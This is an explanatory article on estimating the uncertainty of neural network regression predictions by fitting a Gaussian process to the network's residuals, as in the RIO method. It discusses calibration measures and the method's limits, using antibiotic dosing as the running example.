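# Estimating the uncertainty of neural network predictions by modelling their residuals, and whether the estimates can be trusted in high-stakes use

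## Point predictions, residuals and calibration

Regression is the task of predicting a number from data, such as the load on a power grid, the price of a house or the concentration of a drug in a patient's blood. Neural networks do this well for many kinds of input, but a standard network returns a single value with no indication of how far off it may be. Uncertainty quantification is the study of how to estimate this possible error. One family of methods leaves the trained network unchanged and fits a second model to its residuals, the differences between the observed outcomes and the network's predictions. The second model is often a Gaussian process, a statistical method that returns a spread along with each estimate. Qiu, Meyerson and Miikkulainen (2019) proposed one such method, RIO, in *Quantifying Point-Prediction Uncertainty in Neural Networks via Residual Estimation*.

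The spread matters when dosing vancomycin, an antibiotic for serious bacterial infections, because too little leaves the infection untreated and too much can damage the kidneys. Hospitals therefore aim to keep the "trough", the concentration just before the next dose, within a target range, usually 10–15 or 15–20 mg/L. In *Nephrocast-V*, Ghanbari, Stevens and colleagues (2025) trained a network on intensive-care records from the University of California San Diego to predict a patient's trough two days ahead. The quantity to predict was a steady-state estimate that pharmacists had obtained with dosing software. On test patients, the network's root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error, was 4.17 mg/L. Pharmacists using the dosing software did about as well, with an RMSE of 4.07 mg/L. In *Improving Vancomycin Therapeutic Drug Monitoring With a Deep Learning–Based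 Two-Compartment Predictive Model*, Mao, Xie and colleagues (2026) introduced a network that builds in a two-compartment description of how the drug spreads through the body.

Suppose such a network returns 12.5 mg/L for a patient whose target range is 10–15, and its errors follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve centred on the prediction. If the standard deviation of the errors is 1 mg/L, the trough has a 99% chance of landing in the range, and the clinician can reasonably keep the dose. If the standard deviation is 4.17 mg/L, the same prediction has only a 45% chance of the trough landing in the range, with about 27% on each side of the range, and an early blood sample may be worthwhile. Whether clinicians who see the spread make better choices is a separate, empirical question.

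The figure of 4.17 is also an average, so it will not suit every patient. Ghanbari and colleagues report that when a pharmacist reviewed cases with large errors, the likely causes included kidneys that failed or recovered after treatment began, paralysis, malnutrition and severe obesity. Errors were also larger for high troughs. The network predicted that two of the 15 high troughs in the test comparison would be above the range, while the pharmacists predicted none. This need not be a fault in the network's point predictions, because the prediction that minimises squared error is the mean of the plausible values, which is seldom extreme. However, that single number does not show the one-in-four chance that the level is too high.

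The 12.5 mg/L is a point prediction, a single number with no statement of its likely error. The residual is the observed outcome minus the prediction. If the laboratory later finds 16 mg/L, the residual is +3.5 mg/L, and its positive sign means that the network predicted too low. A predictive distribution assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes of a new case, given its input. A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the new outcome with a stated probability. If the predictive distribution is Gaussian with mean 12.5 mg/L and standard deviation 4.17 mg/L, the 90% prediction interval runs from 5.6 to 19.4 mg/L.

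A predictive distribution lets a clinician ask about the thresholds that matter. Verhaeghe, Dhaese and colleagues (2022), in *Development and evaluation of uncertainty quantifying machine learning models*, worked with piperacillin, another antibiotic, and got their best results from boosted decision trees rather than a network. For one patient the model gave a mean of 123.6 mg/L and a standard deviation of 27.4, which they converted into a 76% chance of a level inside the therapeutic range of roughly 91–160, 13% below it and 11% above. The measured level was 129.6. (Their percentages fit a standard deviation nearer 29 than the printed 27.4, a small discrepancy that does not affect the idea.)

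Prediction intervals are easy to confuse with confidence intervals for a mean. If 100 similar patients have troughs with a standard deviation of 4 mg/L, the 95% confidence interval for the average trough of such patients is about ±0.8 mg/L. The 95% prediction interval for the next patient's trough is about ±8 mg/L, because individuals vary around the average however precisely it is known. With 10,000 patients, the confidence interval shrinks to ±0.08 mg/L and the prediction interval hardly changes. *Population pharmacokinetic modeling of tacrolimus using real-world data for precision dosing* studies a transplant drug in small children. Its prediction interval for a trough combines uncertainty about the individual child, variation from one occasion to the next and the variability that the model leaves unexplained. A dosing decision concerns one child's next trough, so it needs to account for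 all three. Machine-learning papers often use the terms loosely. Qiu and colleagues, for instance, write "confidence interval" for a range around an individual prediction.

The prediction interval in the vancomycin example stays wide with 10,000 patients because much of the uncertainty is aleatoric. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome that would remain even if the true relation between inputs and outcome were known. Two patients with identical records can have different troughs, and more records of the same kind will not help predict the difference. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more data or a better model could reduce it. For example, both the vancomycin and the piperacillin studies excluded patients who were receiving or had recently received renal replacement therapy, in which a machine does the work of the kidneys. Each model's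 error on such patients is largely unknown, and data from them would help reduce this uncertainty.

The boundary depends on the model's inputs. Ghanbari and colleagues note that creatinine, the usual blood marker of kidney function, lags 48–72 hours behind a kidney injury. If the record contains only creatinine, an injury from yesterday shows up as unpredictable scatter. With a faster marker in the record, a model could learn to predict part of that scatter.

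### Gaussian process regression in words

Gaussian process (GP) regression starts with a probability distribution over functions, in which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Most other curve-fitting methods choose a formula, such as a straight line, and find the coefficients that fit the data.

The prior can be pictured as a large bundle of smooth curves on a graph, with creatinine clearance (a measure of how fast the kidneys clear the blood) on the horizontal axis and the network's residual on the vertical axis. Before any data come in, the bundle is centred on zero and fills a band of constant width. Each patient whose outcome is known adds a dot to the graph. Curves that pass far from the dots lose most of their probability, and the ones that keep it run close by. This reweighted bundle is the posterior. It is narrow where dots are dense, wider in the gaps between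 them, and back to its original width well beyond the last dot. The line through its centre is the posterior mean, the best estimate of the residual at each input. The posterior variance measures how widely the remaining curves spread around that line.

The kernel function determines how far the influence of each data point reaches by setting how strongly the values at two inputs are expected to vary together. Common kernels have a length scale, which sets what counts as near. With the radial basis function kernel, two inputs one length scale apart have a prior correlation of 0.61, which falls to 0.14 at two length scales and 0.01 at three. If the length scale is 10 mL/min, data from a patient with a clearance of 60 help predict the value for a patient at 70 but hardly help for one at 90. The noise variance represents the scatter among cases with the same input. When it is large, the posterior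 mean can pass between the data points instead of bending to go through each one.

For example, suppose the function has a prior standard deviation of 4 mg/L, the noise has a standard deviation of 3 mg/L, and the only observation is one patient's residual of +5 mg/L.

| Distance from the observed patient | Posterior mean (mg/L) | Standard deviation of the function | Standard deviation of a new outcome |
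|---|---|---|---|
| Same input | 3.2 | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| One length scale | 1.9 | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| Three length scales | 0.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |

The estimate at the patient's own input is 3.2, less than the residual of 5, because some of that residual is probably noise. Farther from that input, the estimate approaches zero, the prior mean, and the spread returns to its prior size. The last column adds the noise variance, which a prediction interval for a new patient must include. Leaving it out repeats the mistake of using a confidence interval for a mean to predict one patient's outcome.

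GPs are attractive for high-stakes use because their intervals widen away from the data, as they should for an unfamiliar patient. This only works if the kernel's distance reflects whatever makes the patient unfamiliar. A standard GP also uses one noise variance for all cases. Once that variance and the length scale are fixed, the posterior spread depends on where the observed inputs lie, not on the size of the residuals there. A region with widely scattered residuals therefore gets the same band width as a region with small residuals and the same arrangement of inputs.

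### What it means for an uncertainty estimate to be calibrated

Uncertainty estimates are calibrated when their stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a method issues many 90% prediction intervals, about 90% of the outcomes should fall inside them; the share that does is called the coverage. Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration*, also count the accuracy of the predictions as part of calibration, and Qiu and colleagues use the term for making the point prediction itself more accurate, which is better called correction. It is useful to keep calibration separate from accuracy because an inaccurate network can have wide, perfectly calibrated intervals, while an accurate one can have intervals that are much too narrow.

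Calibration alone does not make an estimate useful. Suppose half of a ward's patients are stable, with prediction errors that have a standard deviation of 2 mg/L, and half are unstable, with a standard deviation of 6 mg/L. Giving every patient an interval of ±7.7 mg/L achieves 90% coverage overall. But a stable patient with a prediction of 12.5 mg/L then gets a range of 4.8–20.2 mg/L, which covers everything from undertreatment to overdose, so the clinician cannot act on it. Intervals of ±3.3 mg/L for stable patients and ±9.9 mg/L for unstable ones also achieve 90% coverage. They are narrower on average, at ±6.6 mg/L, and the clinician can use them to decide whom to retest. Sharpness is how narrow the predictive distributions are, whether or not they are correct. The usual aim is to make the distributions as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated.

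The GP in the piperacillin study estimated nearly the same uncertainty for every patient. For patients with an earlier measurement, its standard deviations averaged 28.9 mg/L and varied by only about 0.9 mg/L from case to case, while those of the boosted trees averaged 18.0 mg/L and varied by 8.6 mg/L. Verhaeghe and colleagues concluded that the GP's estimates had "no real clinical value" because the bounds were wide and barely differed between patients. The GP's intervals were not well calibrated either, since they contained more outcomes than they should have. One global adjustment could have improved their calibration, but the output still would not have distinguished risky patients from safe ones.

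Several different properties go by the name of calibration, and a method can have one without the others.

Average calibration compares stated probabilities with frequencies over a whole data set. It is the weakest form of calibration, and Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2019) show how weak it is with an example in *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*. In the example, the outcomes follow a standard Gaussian. The predictive distribution for each case is a Cauchy distribution, a bell-like curve with very heavy tails, whose width is the absolute value of a second Gaussian random number unrelated to the case. The widths are pure noise, but the forecasts have perfect average calibration. This is because the ratio of two independent Gaussian numbers follows a Cauchy distribution exactly, so every stated probability matches its frequency over the data set.

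Calibration at each stated uncertainty level is a stricter test. It requires the errors to have a typical size of 2 among cases with a stated standard deviation of 2, and 6 among cases with a stated standard deviation of 6. The random widths fail because the errors are no larger where the stated width is large. A method that gives every case the same width passes because there is only one level to check.

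Calibration within groups requires the probabilities to hold separately for kinds of cases that someone can identify from the inputs, such as patients with unstable kidneys. Pernot (2023), in *Properties of the ENCE and other MAD-based calibration metrics*, uses the names "consistency" for calibration by stated uncertainty and "adaptivity" for calibration by input features. The difference matters most for rare cases. Take 1,000 cases with 90% intervals:

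| Cases | Number | Outcomes inside the interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 900 | 850 | 94% |
| Rare | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

Overall coverage is exactly on target, but the intervals for the rare cases contain the true value only half the time. If the rare patients are the ones in danger, the method fails where it may matter most. Sorting the cases by stated uncertainty may not reveal the failure either. If both kinds of case receive intervals of similar width, the rare ones are spread through the sorted list, about ten in every hundred, and coverage is near 90% in each part of it. Someone has to identify the rare group and measure its coverage separately. Conformal prediction, a method that sets interval widths from held-out errors, guarantees average coverage under stated assumptions, but the results in the table can occur even when that guarantee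 holds.

A fair test of coverage groups patients by what was on record when the network made its prediction. Checking coverage among patients whose trough turned out to be very high is not a fair test, because even a perfect predictive distribution misses more often among extreme outcomes, which lie in its tails.

Ranking cases by risk is a different property, which requires larger stated uncertainty to go with larger errors, whatever the scale. On the ward above, stated standard deviations of 1 for the stable patients and 3 for the unstable ones would rank the two groups correctly, but they would be half the right size, and the resulting 90% intervals would cover only 59% of outcomes. These estimates are good enough for a hospital that can double-check twenty predictions a day and needs to choose them, but dangerous if someone reads the intervals literally. The uniform ±7.7 intervals have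 the right coverage on average but don't rank the patients at all.

### Measuring calibration, and how the measures mislead

The simplest measure is coverage at a chosen level. It is easy to interpret, but also easy to satisfy by widening the intervals until enough outcomes fall inside. A method can also have the right 95% intervals and quite wrong 50% ones if the shape of its predictive distribution is off. Checking several levels, such as 50%, 80%, 90% and 95%, catches this. The Coverage Calibration Error in *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (2026) combines such checks into one number, but it still averages over test cases, so it can hide poor calibration in some groups of cases. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025), which compares methods on optical pulse recordings, describes the same problem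 and the standard partial remedy of sorting the test cases into bins and checking each bin.

The expected normalised calibration error (ENCE), which Levi and colleagues introduced, does this for calibration at each stated uncertainty level. One sorts the test cases by stated standard deviation and cuts the list into B bins of equal size. For each bin one computes the root of the mean stated variance (RMV) and the root mean squared error (RMSE), and then averages the relative gaps:

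ENCE = (1/B) × Σ |RMV − RMSE| / RMV, with the sum running over the bins.

Suppose three bins have stated uncertainties of 2, 4 and 6 mg/L and actual errors of 2.5, 4 and 9 mg/L. The gaps are 25%, 0% and 50% of the stated values, so the ENCE, which is their average, is 25%. An ENCE of zero would mean that the stated and actual values match in every bin.

An estimate can have an ENCE of zero without being useful. For example, assigning the same standard deviation to every case, equal to the overall error, gives an ENCE of zero apart from sampling noise. Levi and colleagues therefore suggest also reporting the coefficient of variation of the stated standard deviations, which is their spread divided by their mean. From the numbers above, it is about 0.03 for the piperacillin GP and 0.48 for the boosted trees.

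Even calibrated uncertainty estimates give a non-zero ENCE, and Pernot showed that it grows with the square root of the number of bins. In a simulation with 5,000 cases and perfect uncertainty estimates, 36 bins gave an ENCE of about 5%. This happens because each bin's RMSE fluctuates by chance, and taking absolute values stops the fluctuations from cancelling. If the errors are Gaussian, calibrated estimates give an ENCE of roughly the square root of B/(πM), where B is the number of bins and M the number of cases. The formula gives 4.8% for 5,000 cases and 36 bins, and 8% for 500 cases and 10 bins. An ENCE of 8% on a small test set may therefore be due entirely to chance, and ENCEs from studies with different bin counts are not comparable. Pernot recommends computing the ENCE for a series of bin counts, plotting it against the square root of the count and extending the line back to zero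 bins. On a set of 13,885 molecular energies for which the original study had reported about 5%, the extrapolated value was about 2%. A few very large errors can also distort the ENCE, since it uses squared errors.

The negative log predictive density (NLPD) scores each case separately and needs no bins. It is the negative logarithm of the probability density that the predictive distribution assigned to the outcome that occurred. For a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation s, an outcome y costs

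½ log(2πs²) + (y − μ)² / (2s²),

with natural logarithms, and lower is better. The squared term makes overconfidence expensive, and the logarithm charges for width. Take an error of 3. With s = 1 the cost is 0.92 + 4.50 = 5.42. With s = 3 it is 2.02 + 0.50 = 2.52, the lowest possible for that error. Widening further to s = 10 raises it again, to 3.27. Over many cases the average is lowest when the predictive distribution is the true one, which makes the NLPD a "proper" scoring rule: nobody can improve their expected score by stating something other than what they believe.

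The Gaussian score combines accuracy and the quality of the uncertainty estimates in one number, so a more accurate network with poorly calibrated intervals can score better than a less accurate one with well-calibrated intervals. The score also means little on its own, because changing the unit from mg/L to g/L lowers it by 6.9 per case without changing any prediction. It is also sensitive to single large errors. An error of 10 with s = 1 scores about 51, which is enough to raise the average over a hundred cases by half a point.

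These measures can give contradictory results for the same predictions. In the piperacillin study, the GP's stated standard deviations averaged 28.9 mg/L while its RMSE was 34.0 mg/L, so comparing variances suggests it was overconfident. But its intervals contained more outcomes than stated, by about 14 percentage points on average across levels, so comparing coverage suggests it was too cautious. The most likely explanation is a small number of very large errors, because squaring gives them a large weight in the RMSE, while each counts as only one miss in the coverage.

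Wibbeke and colleagues tested how common such conflicts are. They trained ensembles of five networks on 16 real and 10 synthetic data sets and compared how 13 measures ranked the results. The measures fell into two clusters. The NLPD and other proper scores ranked the real data sets much as the plain RMSE did, while measures based on bins or coverage levels, including ENCE, gave a different and partly reversed order. The researchers then applied four methods for readjusting the uncertainty estimates. For nearly every data set and method, at least one measure improved and another worsened, so an author who wants to report success can usually choose a measure that shows an improvement.

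Some of this disagreement is expected, because proper scores reward accuracy by design and a network can predict well on a data set where its intervals are poorly calibrated. The clusters do show that a good NLPD is weak evidence of calibration when the networks being compared differ in accuracy.

To test which measures can be trusted, Wibbeke and colleagues simulated predictions whose errors matched their stated standard deviations, then deliberately distorted them. They counted a measure as detecting the distortion if it worsened by at least 3%. Most proper scores, including the NLPD, did not detect a uniform 10% cut in the standard deviations. Such a cut raises the expected Gaussian NLPD by only about 0.012, even though it lowers the coverage of a 90% interval to 86%. A percentage threshold is also poorly suited to the NLPD because the score's zero point depends on the unit of measurement.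 The NLPD did detect the distortion when both the predictions and the standard deviations were changed.

ENCE and the coverage width-based criterion, which combines average interval width with a steep penalty for undercoverage, were the most dependable measures, and the authors recommend ENCE. That recommendation should carry less weight because the simulated damage consisted largely of mismatches between stated and actual error, which ENCE directly measures. The authors concede that it has "structural advantages". Ranking measures on such a test also cannot show whether a method is calibrated within groups that its stated uncertainties do not distinguish. It is sensible to report coverage at several levels, ENCE with its bin count and the NLPD together, and to repeat the coverage count for every group whose errors would have serious consequences.

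That last step is difficult because rare groups seldom have enough cases. Wibbeke and colleagues found the measures consistent only with at least 500 to 1,000 samples, at around 100 per bin. With 15 patients in a group, a perfectly calibrated 90% interval would still cover 12 or fewer of them about 18% of the time. Observed coverage of 80% or 90% in so small a group is therefore only weak evidence of whether the intervals are sound.

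## How a Gaussian process is fitted to a network's residuals

*Learning to Estimate Point-Prediction Uncertainty and Correct Output in Neural Networks*, a 2019 workshop paper by Qiu, Meyerson and Miikkulainen, sets out RIO in seven equations. The first four cover fitting the GP to a trained network's residuals, and the last three prediction for a new case.

### The residuals and the kernel

Take n training cases. Case i has an input xᵢ, usually a list of numbers such as a patient's age, weight and creatinine. It also has an observed outcome yᵢ and the network's prediction ŷᵢ. Its residual is

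rᵢ = yᵢ − ŷᵢ, for i = 1, …, n. (1)

Qiu and colleagues compute the residuals on the training set. A network usually fits its training cases better than new ones, so these residuals can be too small.

The next step is to choose a kernel. RIO adds two of them:

k_c((xᵢ, ŷᵢ), (xⱼ, ŷⱼ)) = k_in(xᵢ, xⱼ) + k_out(ŷᵢ, ŷⱼ). (2)

Here k_in compares the inputs of the two cases, k_out compares the network's predictions for them, and the subscript c stands for "composite". With radial basis function kernels for both parts, the sum becomes

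k_c = σ_in² exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / (2 l_in²)) + σ_out² exp(−(ŷᵢ − ŷⱼ)² / (2 l_out²)). (3)

The double bars denote the straight-line distance between two inputs. Each kernel has its own length scale, l_in or l_out. The signal variances σ_in² and σ_out² set how much of the residual each kernel can account for.

Adding the kernels means assuming that the residual is the sum of two unrelated functions, one of the input and one of the prediction, plus noise. Suppose a network predicts too low for severely obese patients, and also whenever its output is above 20 mg/L. The input kernel can model the error for obese patients because they have similar weights. The error at high outputs is harder to model from the inputs, because many different combinations of age, weight and creatinine lead to a prediction above 20 mg/L. The output kernel can model it because those predictions are close together.

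Adding the kernels lets one case affect the estimate for another if either their inputs or their predictions are close, whereas multiplying them would require both to be close.

Equation 3 has a single length scale for all the inputs, so an irrelevant measurement adds as much to the distance between two patients as an important one that varies on the same scale. This problem gets worse as the number of inputs grows. One data set in the RIO tests has 384 inputs. If these were independent Gaussian numbers with a standard deviation of 1, about 95% of pairs of cases would be between 26 and 30 units apart, so a case would have almost no near neighbours. Correlation between real inputs reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Qiu and colleagues give this as one reason for the output kernel, which can still work when the distance between inputs carries no useful information.

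### Fitting the five hyperparameters

The five hyperparameters are the two signal variances, the two length scales and a noise variance σ_n². RIO assumes that the residuals are jointly Gaussian with mean zero and covariance matrix K_c + σ_n² I. The n × n matrix K_c holds the kernel value for each pair of training cases. I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the noise adds to each residual's variance but not to its covariance with the others.

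The marginal likelihood is the probability density that this distribution assigns to the residuals that actually occurred. Fitting means searching for the five values that make its logarithm as large as possible:

log p(r | X, ŷ) = −½ rᵀ (K_c + σ_n² I)⁻¹ r − ½ log |K_c + σ_n² I| − (n/2) log 2π. (4)

Here r is the column of all n residuals, X is all the inputs and ŷ is all the predictions. The superscript T turns a column into a row, ⁻¹ denotes the matrix inverse and the vertical bars denote the determinant. The workshop paper omits the inverse from the first term, evidently by mistake, since a Gaussian density requires it. The first term penalizes residuals that would be surprising under the assumed covariance. The second penalizes spreading probability over a wide range of possible residuals, which stops the search from simply inflating the variances. The third is a constant.

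An example with two training cases shows how equation 4 separates pattern from noise. Their inputs are 0 and 0.5, and the network's predictions are 10 and 10.5. Two settings both give each residual a total variance of 2.5. In the smooth setting, the signal variances and length scales are all 1 and the noise variance is 0.5, so the two residuals have a covariance of 1.77. In the noisy setting, all of the variance is noise, so the covariance is zero.

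| Residuals | Log marginal likelihood, smooth setting | Log marginal likelihood, noisy setting |
|---|---|---|
| +2 and +2 | −3.35 | −4.35 |
| +2 and −2 | −7.85 | −4.35 |

The smooth setting makes the data 2.7 times as probable as the noisy setting does when the neighbours have the same error, but the noisy setting makes the data 33 times as probable when they have opposite errors. With thousands of cases, many such comparisons determine the length scales, the split between signal and noise, and the weight each kernel gets. Qiu and colleagues note that the less useful kernel usually ends up with the smaller signal variance, so a poor choice of inputs doesn't necessarily ruin the fit.

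The noise variance σ_n² includes everything that the kernels cannot represent, not only aleatoric uncertainty. In their theoretical analysis, Qiu and colleagues allow the outcome to contain real structure that the GP cannot distinguish from noise, and the optimal noise variance then includes the variance of that structure. NVIDIA's *Uncertainty Quantification* describes an extreme case from fluid dynamics. A steady simulation of averaged flow gives the same answer each time it runs, so there is no randomness to estimate. If a network trained on such simulations also learns a noise variance, that variance measures the network's misfit. A large σ_n² is therefore weak evidence that outcomes are inherently unpredictable, because a better network or kernel might reduce it.

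### Predicting the residual of a new case

When a new case arrives, the network takes its input x_new and returns ŷ_new as usual. The GP then compares this pair with every training case. Let k_new be the column of the n kernel values between the new case and the training cases. The estimated residual is

r̄_new = k_newᵀ (K_c + σ_n² I)⁻¹ r, (5)

and its variance is

var(r_new) = k_c((x_new, ŷ_new), (x_new, ŷ_new)) − k_newᵀ (K_c + σ_n² I)⁻¹ k_new. (6)

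Equation 5 is a weighted sum of the training residuals. Training cases close to the new one tend to get more weight, and the inverse matrix keeps near-duplicates from each counting as independent evidence. Equation 6 starts from the variance before any data, σ_in² + σ_out², and subtracts the amount by which the training cases reduce it.

The final output combines the network and the GP:

ŷ′_new ~ N(ŷ_new + r̄_new, var(r_new)). (7)

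The symbol ~ means "is distributed as", and N(a, b) is a Gaussian with mean a and variance b. The mean is the network's prediction plus the correction. The variance measures the GP's uncertainty about the residual.

Fitting a GP to residuals gives the same result as fitting one directly to the outcomes with the network as its starting guess. Yonsei University's *Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* gives the general formulas for a GP whose prior mean is some function h instead of zero. These reduce to equations 5 to 7 when h is the network. The bundle of curves is centred on the network's predictions before any data come in, and the training outcomes pull it up or down.

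### A worked example with one training case

Suppose the only training case has input 0, a network prediction of 10 and an outcome of 12, so the residual is 2. Let both signal variances and both length scales be 1, and let the noise variance be 0.5. With one case, the matrix K_c + σ_n² I is the single number 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5.

Suppose a new case has input 0.5 and a network prediction of 10.5. Each kernel gives exp(−0.5² / 2) = 0.8825, so their sum is 1.765. The correction is 1.765 / 2.5 × 2 = 1.41, which raises the prediction to 11.9. The variance from equation 6 is 2 − 1.765² / 2.5 = 0.75. A new outcome also has noise, so its total variance is 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25, and the 95% prediction interval runs from 9.7 to 14.1.

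| New case | Sum of kernels | Correction | Variance from equation 6 | Total variance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0.5, ŷ = 10.5 | 1.77 | 1.41 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 9.7 to 14.1 |
| x = 5, ŷ = 10.5 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 1.69 | 2.19 | 8.3 to 14.1 |
| x = 5, ŷ = 20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 16.9 to 23.1 |
| x = 500, ŷ = 20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 16.9 to 23.1 |

In the second row, the input is five length scales from the training case, so the input kernel contributes nothing. The prediction is still close to 10, so the output kernel provides half of the original correction. In the third row, neither the input nor the prediction is near the training case, so the correction disappears and the variance returns to its prior value. Moving the input from 5 to 500 then changes neither the correction nor the variance.

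### The missing noise variance

The example adds the noise variance, 0.5, to the result of equation 6, but equation 7 as printed omits it. In equation 6, the noise variance appears only inside the inverse, where it limits how much the GP can learn from each training residual. The result covers only the uncertainty about the underlying residual function, so a prediction interval for a new outcome needs the variance var(r_new) + σ_n². Without the noise variance, the interval in the first row of the table would run from 10.2 to 13.6 and contain only 87% of outcomes, even if the rest of the model were right.

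Leaving the noise out of the interval does more harm as the data set grows, because the uncertainty about the function shrinks and the noise does not. On a data set of 45,730 protein structures, Qiu and colleagues report an RMSE of 4.08 for RIO and a fitted noise variance of 15.71. The squared RMSE is 16.6, so if the model is roughly right, the uncertainty about the function has a variance of about 0.9. A 95% interval based on that variance alone would be ±1.9 and would cover about 36% of outcomes. Including the noise would widen it to ±8.0.

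Their reported scores suggest that they did include the noise in their experiments and left it out only in the printed formula. Their NLPD on the protein data is 2.826, which is exactly the score of a Gaussian with a variance of 15.71 and an RMSE of 4.08. With a variance of 0.9, the score would have been close to 10. For the plain GP that they ran on the data set with 384 inputs, a variance equal to its fitted noise of 2,712 also reproduces the reported score of 5.372.

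Someone who programs RIO from the equations could still repeat the error. GP software commonly offers two variances, one for the function and one for a new observation, and they are easy to mix up. Cognizant's *Code and supporting materials for the ICLR 2020 RIO paper* (2020) puts the functions that run RIO in util.py, and anyone who reuses them should check there which variance they return.

### The variance does not depend on nearby residuals

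Once the hyperparameters are fixed, the GP's spread does not depend on the size of nearby residuals, because the residuals r appear in equation 5 but not in equation 6. If the residual in the worked example were 20 instead of 2, the correction for the nearby case would rise from 1.41 to 14.1, but the total variance would still be 1.25.

Suppose next that two training cases have the same input and the same network prediction, but their residuals are +5 and −5. The residuals cancel, so the correction at that point is zero. The variance from equation 6 is 0.22 and the total variance is 0.72, which gives a 95% interval of ±1.7 around the network's prediction. Both observed outcomes lie far outside it. Residuals of +0.1 and −0.1 would have produced the same interval, because the GP would still have two observations at this point and equation 6 would reduce the variance by the same amount.

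Large residuals increase the fitted variances, which widen the intervals through equation 4, but they do so for all inputs. In the earlier example of the ward, the errors have standard deviations of 2 mg/L for stable patients and 6 mg/L for unstable ones. If these errors have no pattern that the kernels can capture, the best single noise variance is the average of 4 and 36, or 20. With plenty of data in both groups, every patient gets a 90% interval of about ±7.4 mg/L, which covers nearly all outcomes for stable patients but only 78% for unstable ones.

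The output kernel does not solve this. It lets the GP learn that the network predicts too low on average when its output is high, but not that the network's errors are more scattered there, because the GP models only the average error as a function of the case. Qiu and colleagues prove that the GP's uncertainty tends to be higher for a network with more variable residuals, but their result compares different networks, not different patients under the same network.

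The split between signal and noise limits how much the intervals can vary in width. The total variance is never below σ_n², and in the worked example it is never above 2.5, so the widest interval there is at most √5 (about 2.2) times as wide as the narrowest. On the protein data, noise seems to make up about 94% of the typical total variance, so most cases must have intervals of nearly the same width. Such intervals would give a hospital little help in choosing which predictions to double-check.

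### The ceiling on the variance

Equation 6 subtracts a non-negative term from σ_in² + σ_out², so the total variance for a new outcome cannot exceed σ_in² + σ_out² + σ_n², however unusual the case is. In the example, this limit is 2.5, so the interval is never wider than ±3.1.

The ceiling reflects the training residuals, because the hyperparameters were fitted to them using equation 4. The total is often close to the average squared residual, although it can be larger when the length scales are long. In effect, RIO treats a completely unfamiliar case as a typical training case about which it has no specific information. The network's errors are often much larger on unfamiliar cases than on the training set, so this treatment is often unreasonable.

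The networks in the RIO tests used the ReLU activation function, which passes positive values through and sets negative ones to zero. Far from the data, the output of such a network follows a straight line. Suppose the prediction is 20 at x = 5 and rises by 2 for each further unit of x, while the true outcome levels off at 20. At x = 500, the network predicts 1,010. RIO makes no correction, and its 95% interval, about 1,007 to 1,013, is almost a thousand units from the true outcome and no wider than it was at x = 5.

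The output kernel can keep the total variance below the ceiling even for an unfamiliar case. Suppose, with the hyperparameters of the worked example, that 100 training cases have very different inputs but network predictions all close to 10.5. The network also predicts 10.5 for a new case whose input is far from all of theirs. Because many training cases have similar predictions, the output kernel contributes almost no uncertainty, and the total variance is 1.51, well below the ceiling of 2.5. The interval is therefore narrower, even though nothing is known about cases with such an input.

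The vancomycin study of Ghanbari and colleagues excluded patients on renal replacement therapy, but its network could still predict an ordinary 12.5 mg/L for one. A residual GP fitted to the study's patients would have been fitted to many similar predictions. Even its widest possible 95% interval would be about ±8.2 mg/L if the hyperparameters matched the network's test RMSE of 4.17 mg/L, and an average patient would get the same width without a GP. A hospital would therefore need to check separately whether the patient belongs to the population on which the network was trained.

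### Large data sets and inducing points

Exact GP regression has to store the n × n matrix K_c and solve equations with it, so memory grows with n² and computing time with n³. The largest data set in the RIO tests has 515,345 cases, 80% of which are used for training. For that training set, K_c would have about 170 billion entries and take up about 1.4 terabytes at double precision.

Qiu and colleagues instead use a sparse approximation, the stochastic variational Gaussian process (SVGP). It summarises the function by its values at m inducing points, which are artificial cases whose positions the fitting procedure can choose. In RIO, each point needs a position among the inputs and another among the network's outputs, because the kernel compares both. The method represents the unknown function values at these points with a joint Gaussian distribution. It fits this distribution, the positions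 of the points and the five hyperparameters together by maximising a lower bound on the marginal likelihood in equation 4, since computing the exact value would require the large matrix. For a new case, it averages over the possible values at the inducing points, which again gives a Gaussian with a mean and a variance.

The time for each pass over the data then grows with nm² and the memory with nm. Qiu and colleagues used 50 inducing points for every data set, which reduces the leading term in the computing time by a factor of about 68 million on the largest one. The approximation can also work through the data in small random batches, so the computation in each step depends on the size of the batch and not on n. Qiu and colleagues report that fitting the GP took 149 seconds on the protein data, about the same as training the network, and 1,993 seconds on the largest data set, compared with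 1,136 for the network.

Fifty inducing points may be too few to describe a complicated residual function in a space with hundreds of inputs. Detail they cannot represent tends to end up in the noise variance, which is the same for every case. Equation 6 also no longer applies exactly, because the variance falls near the inducing points rather than near every training case. The ceiling far from all inducing points is unchanged, so a region with many training cases but no inducing point can get a variance close to it. The variance still does not depend on the size of nearby residuals, except through their influence on where the inducing points were placed.

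Computing an SVGP still requires a Cholesky decomposition, a matrix factorisation whose computation grows with m³ and becomes slow with thousands of inducing points. *Inverse-Free Sparse Variational Gaussian Processes* (2026) tests ways to train without it. On two benchmark problems with 10 and 64 inducing points, only the variant that combined natural-gradient updates with a rescaling of the means at the inducing points matched the methods that use the factorisation. This is a proof of concept, because the factorisation is already fast at these sizes, and avoiding it would save little time for RIO with 50 points.

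### Forerunners in computer simulation and mapping

Statisticians had been fitting GPs to the errors of other models for decades before RIO. In *Bayesian calibration of computer models* (2001), Kennedy and O'Hagan did this for simulators, which compute the behaviour of a physical system from equations. They modelled a field measurement as the sum of a scaled simulator output, measurement noise and a discrepancy, which is the systematic gap between the simulator and reality. They gave the discrepancy a GP prior over the experimental conditions.

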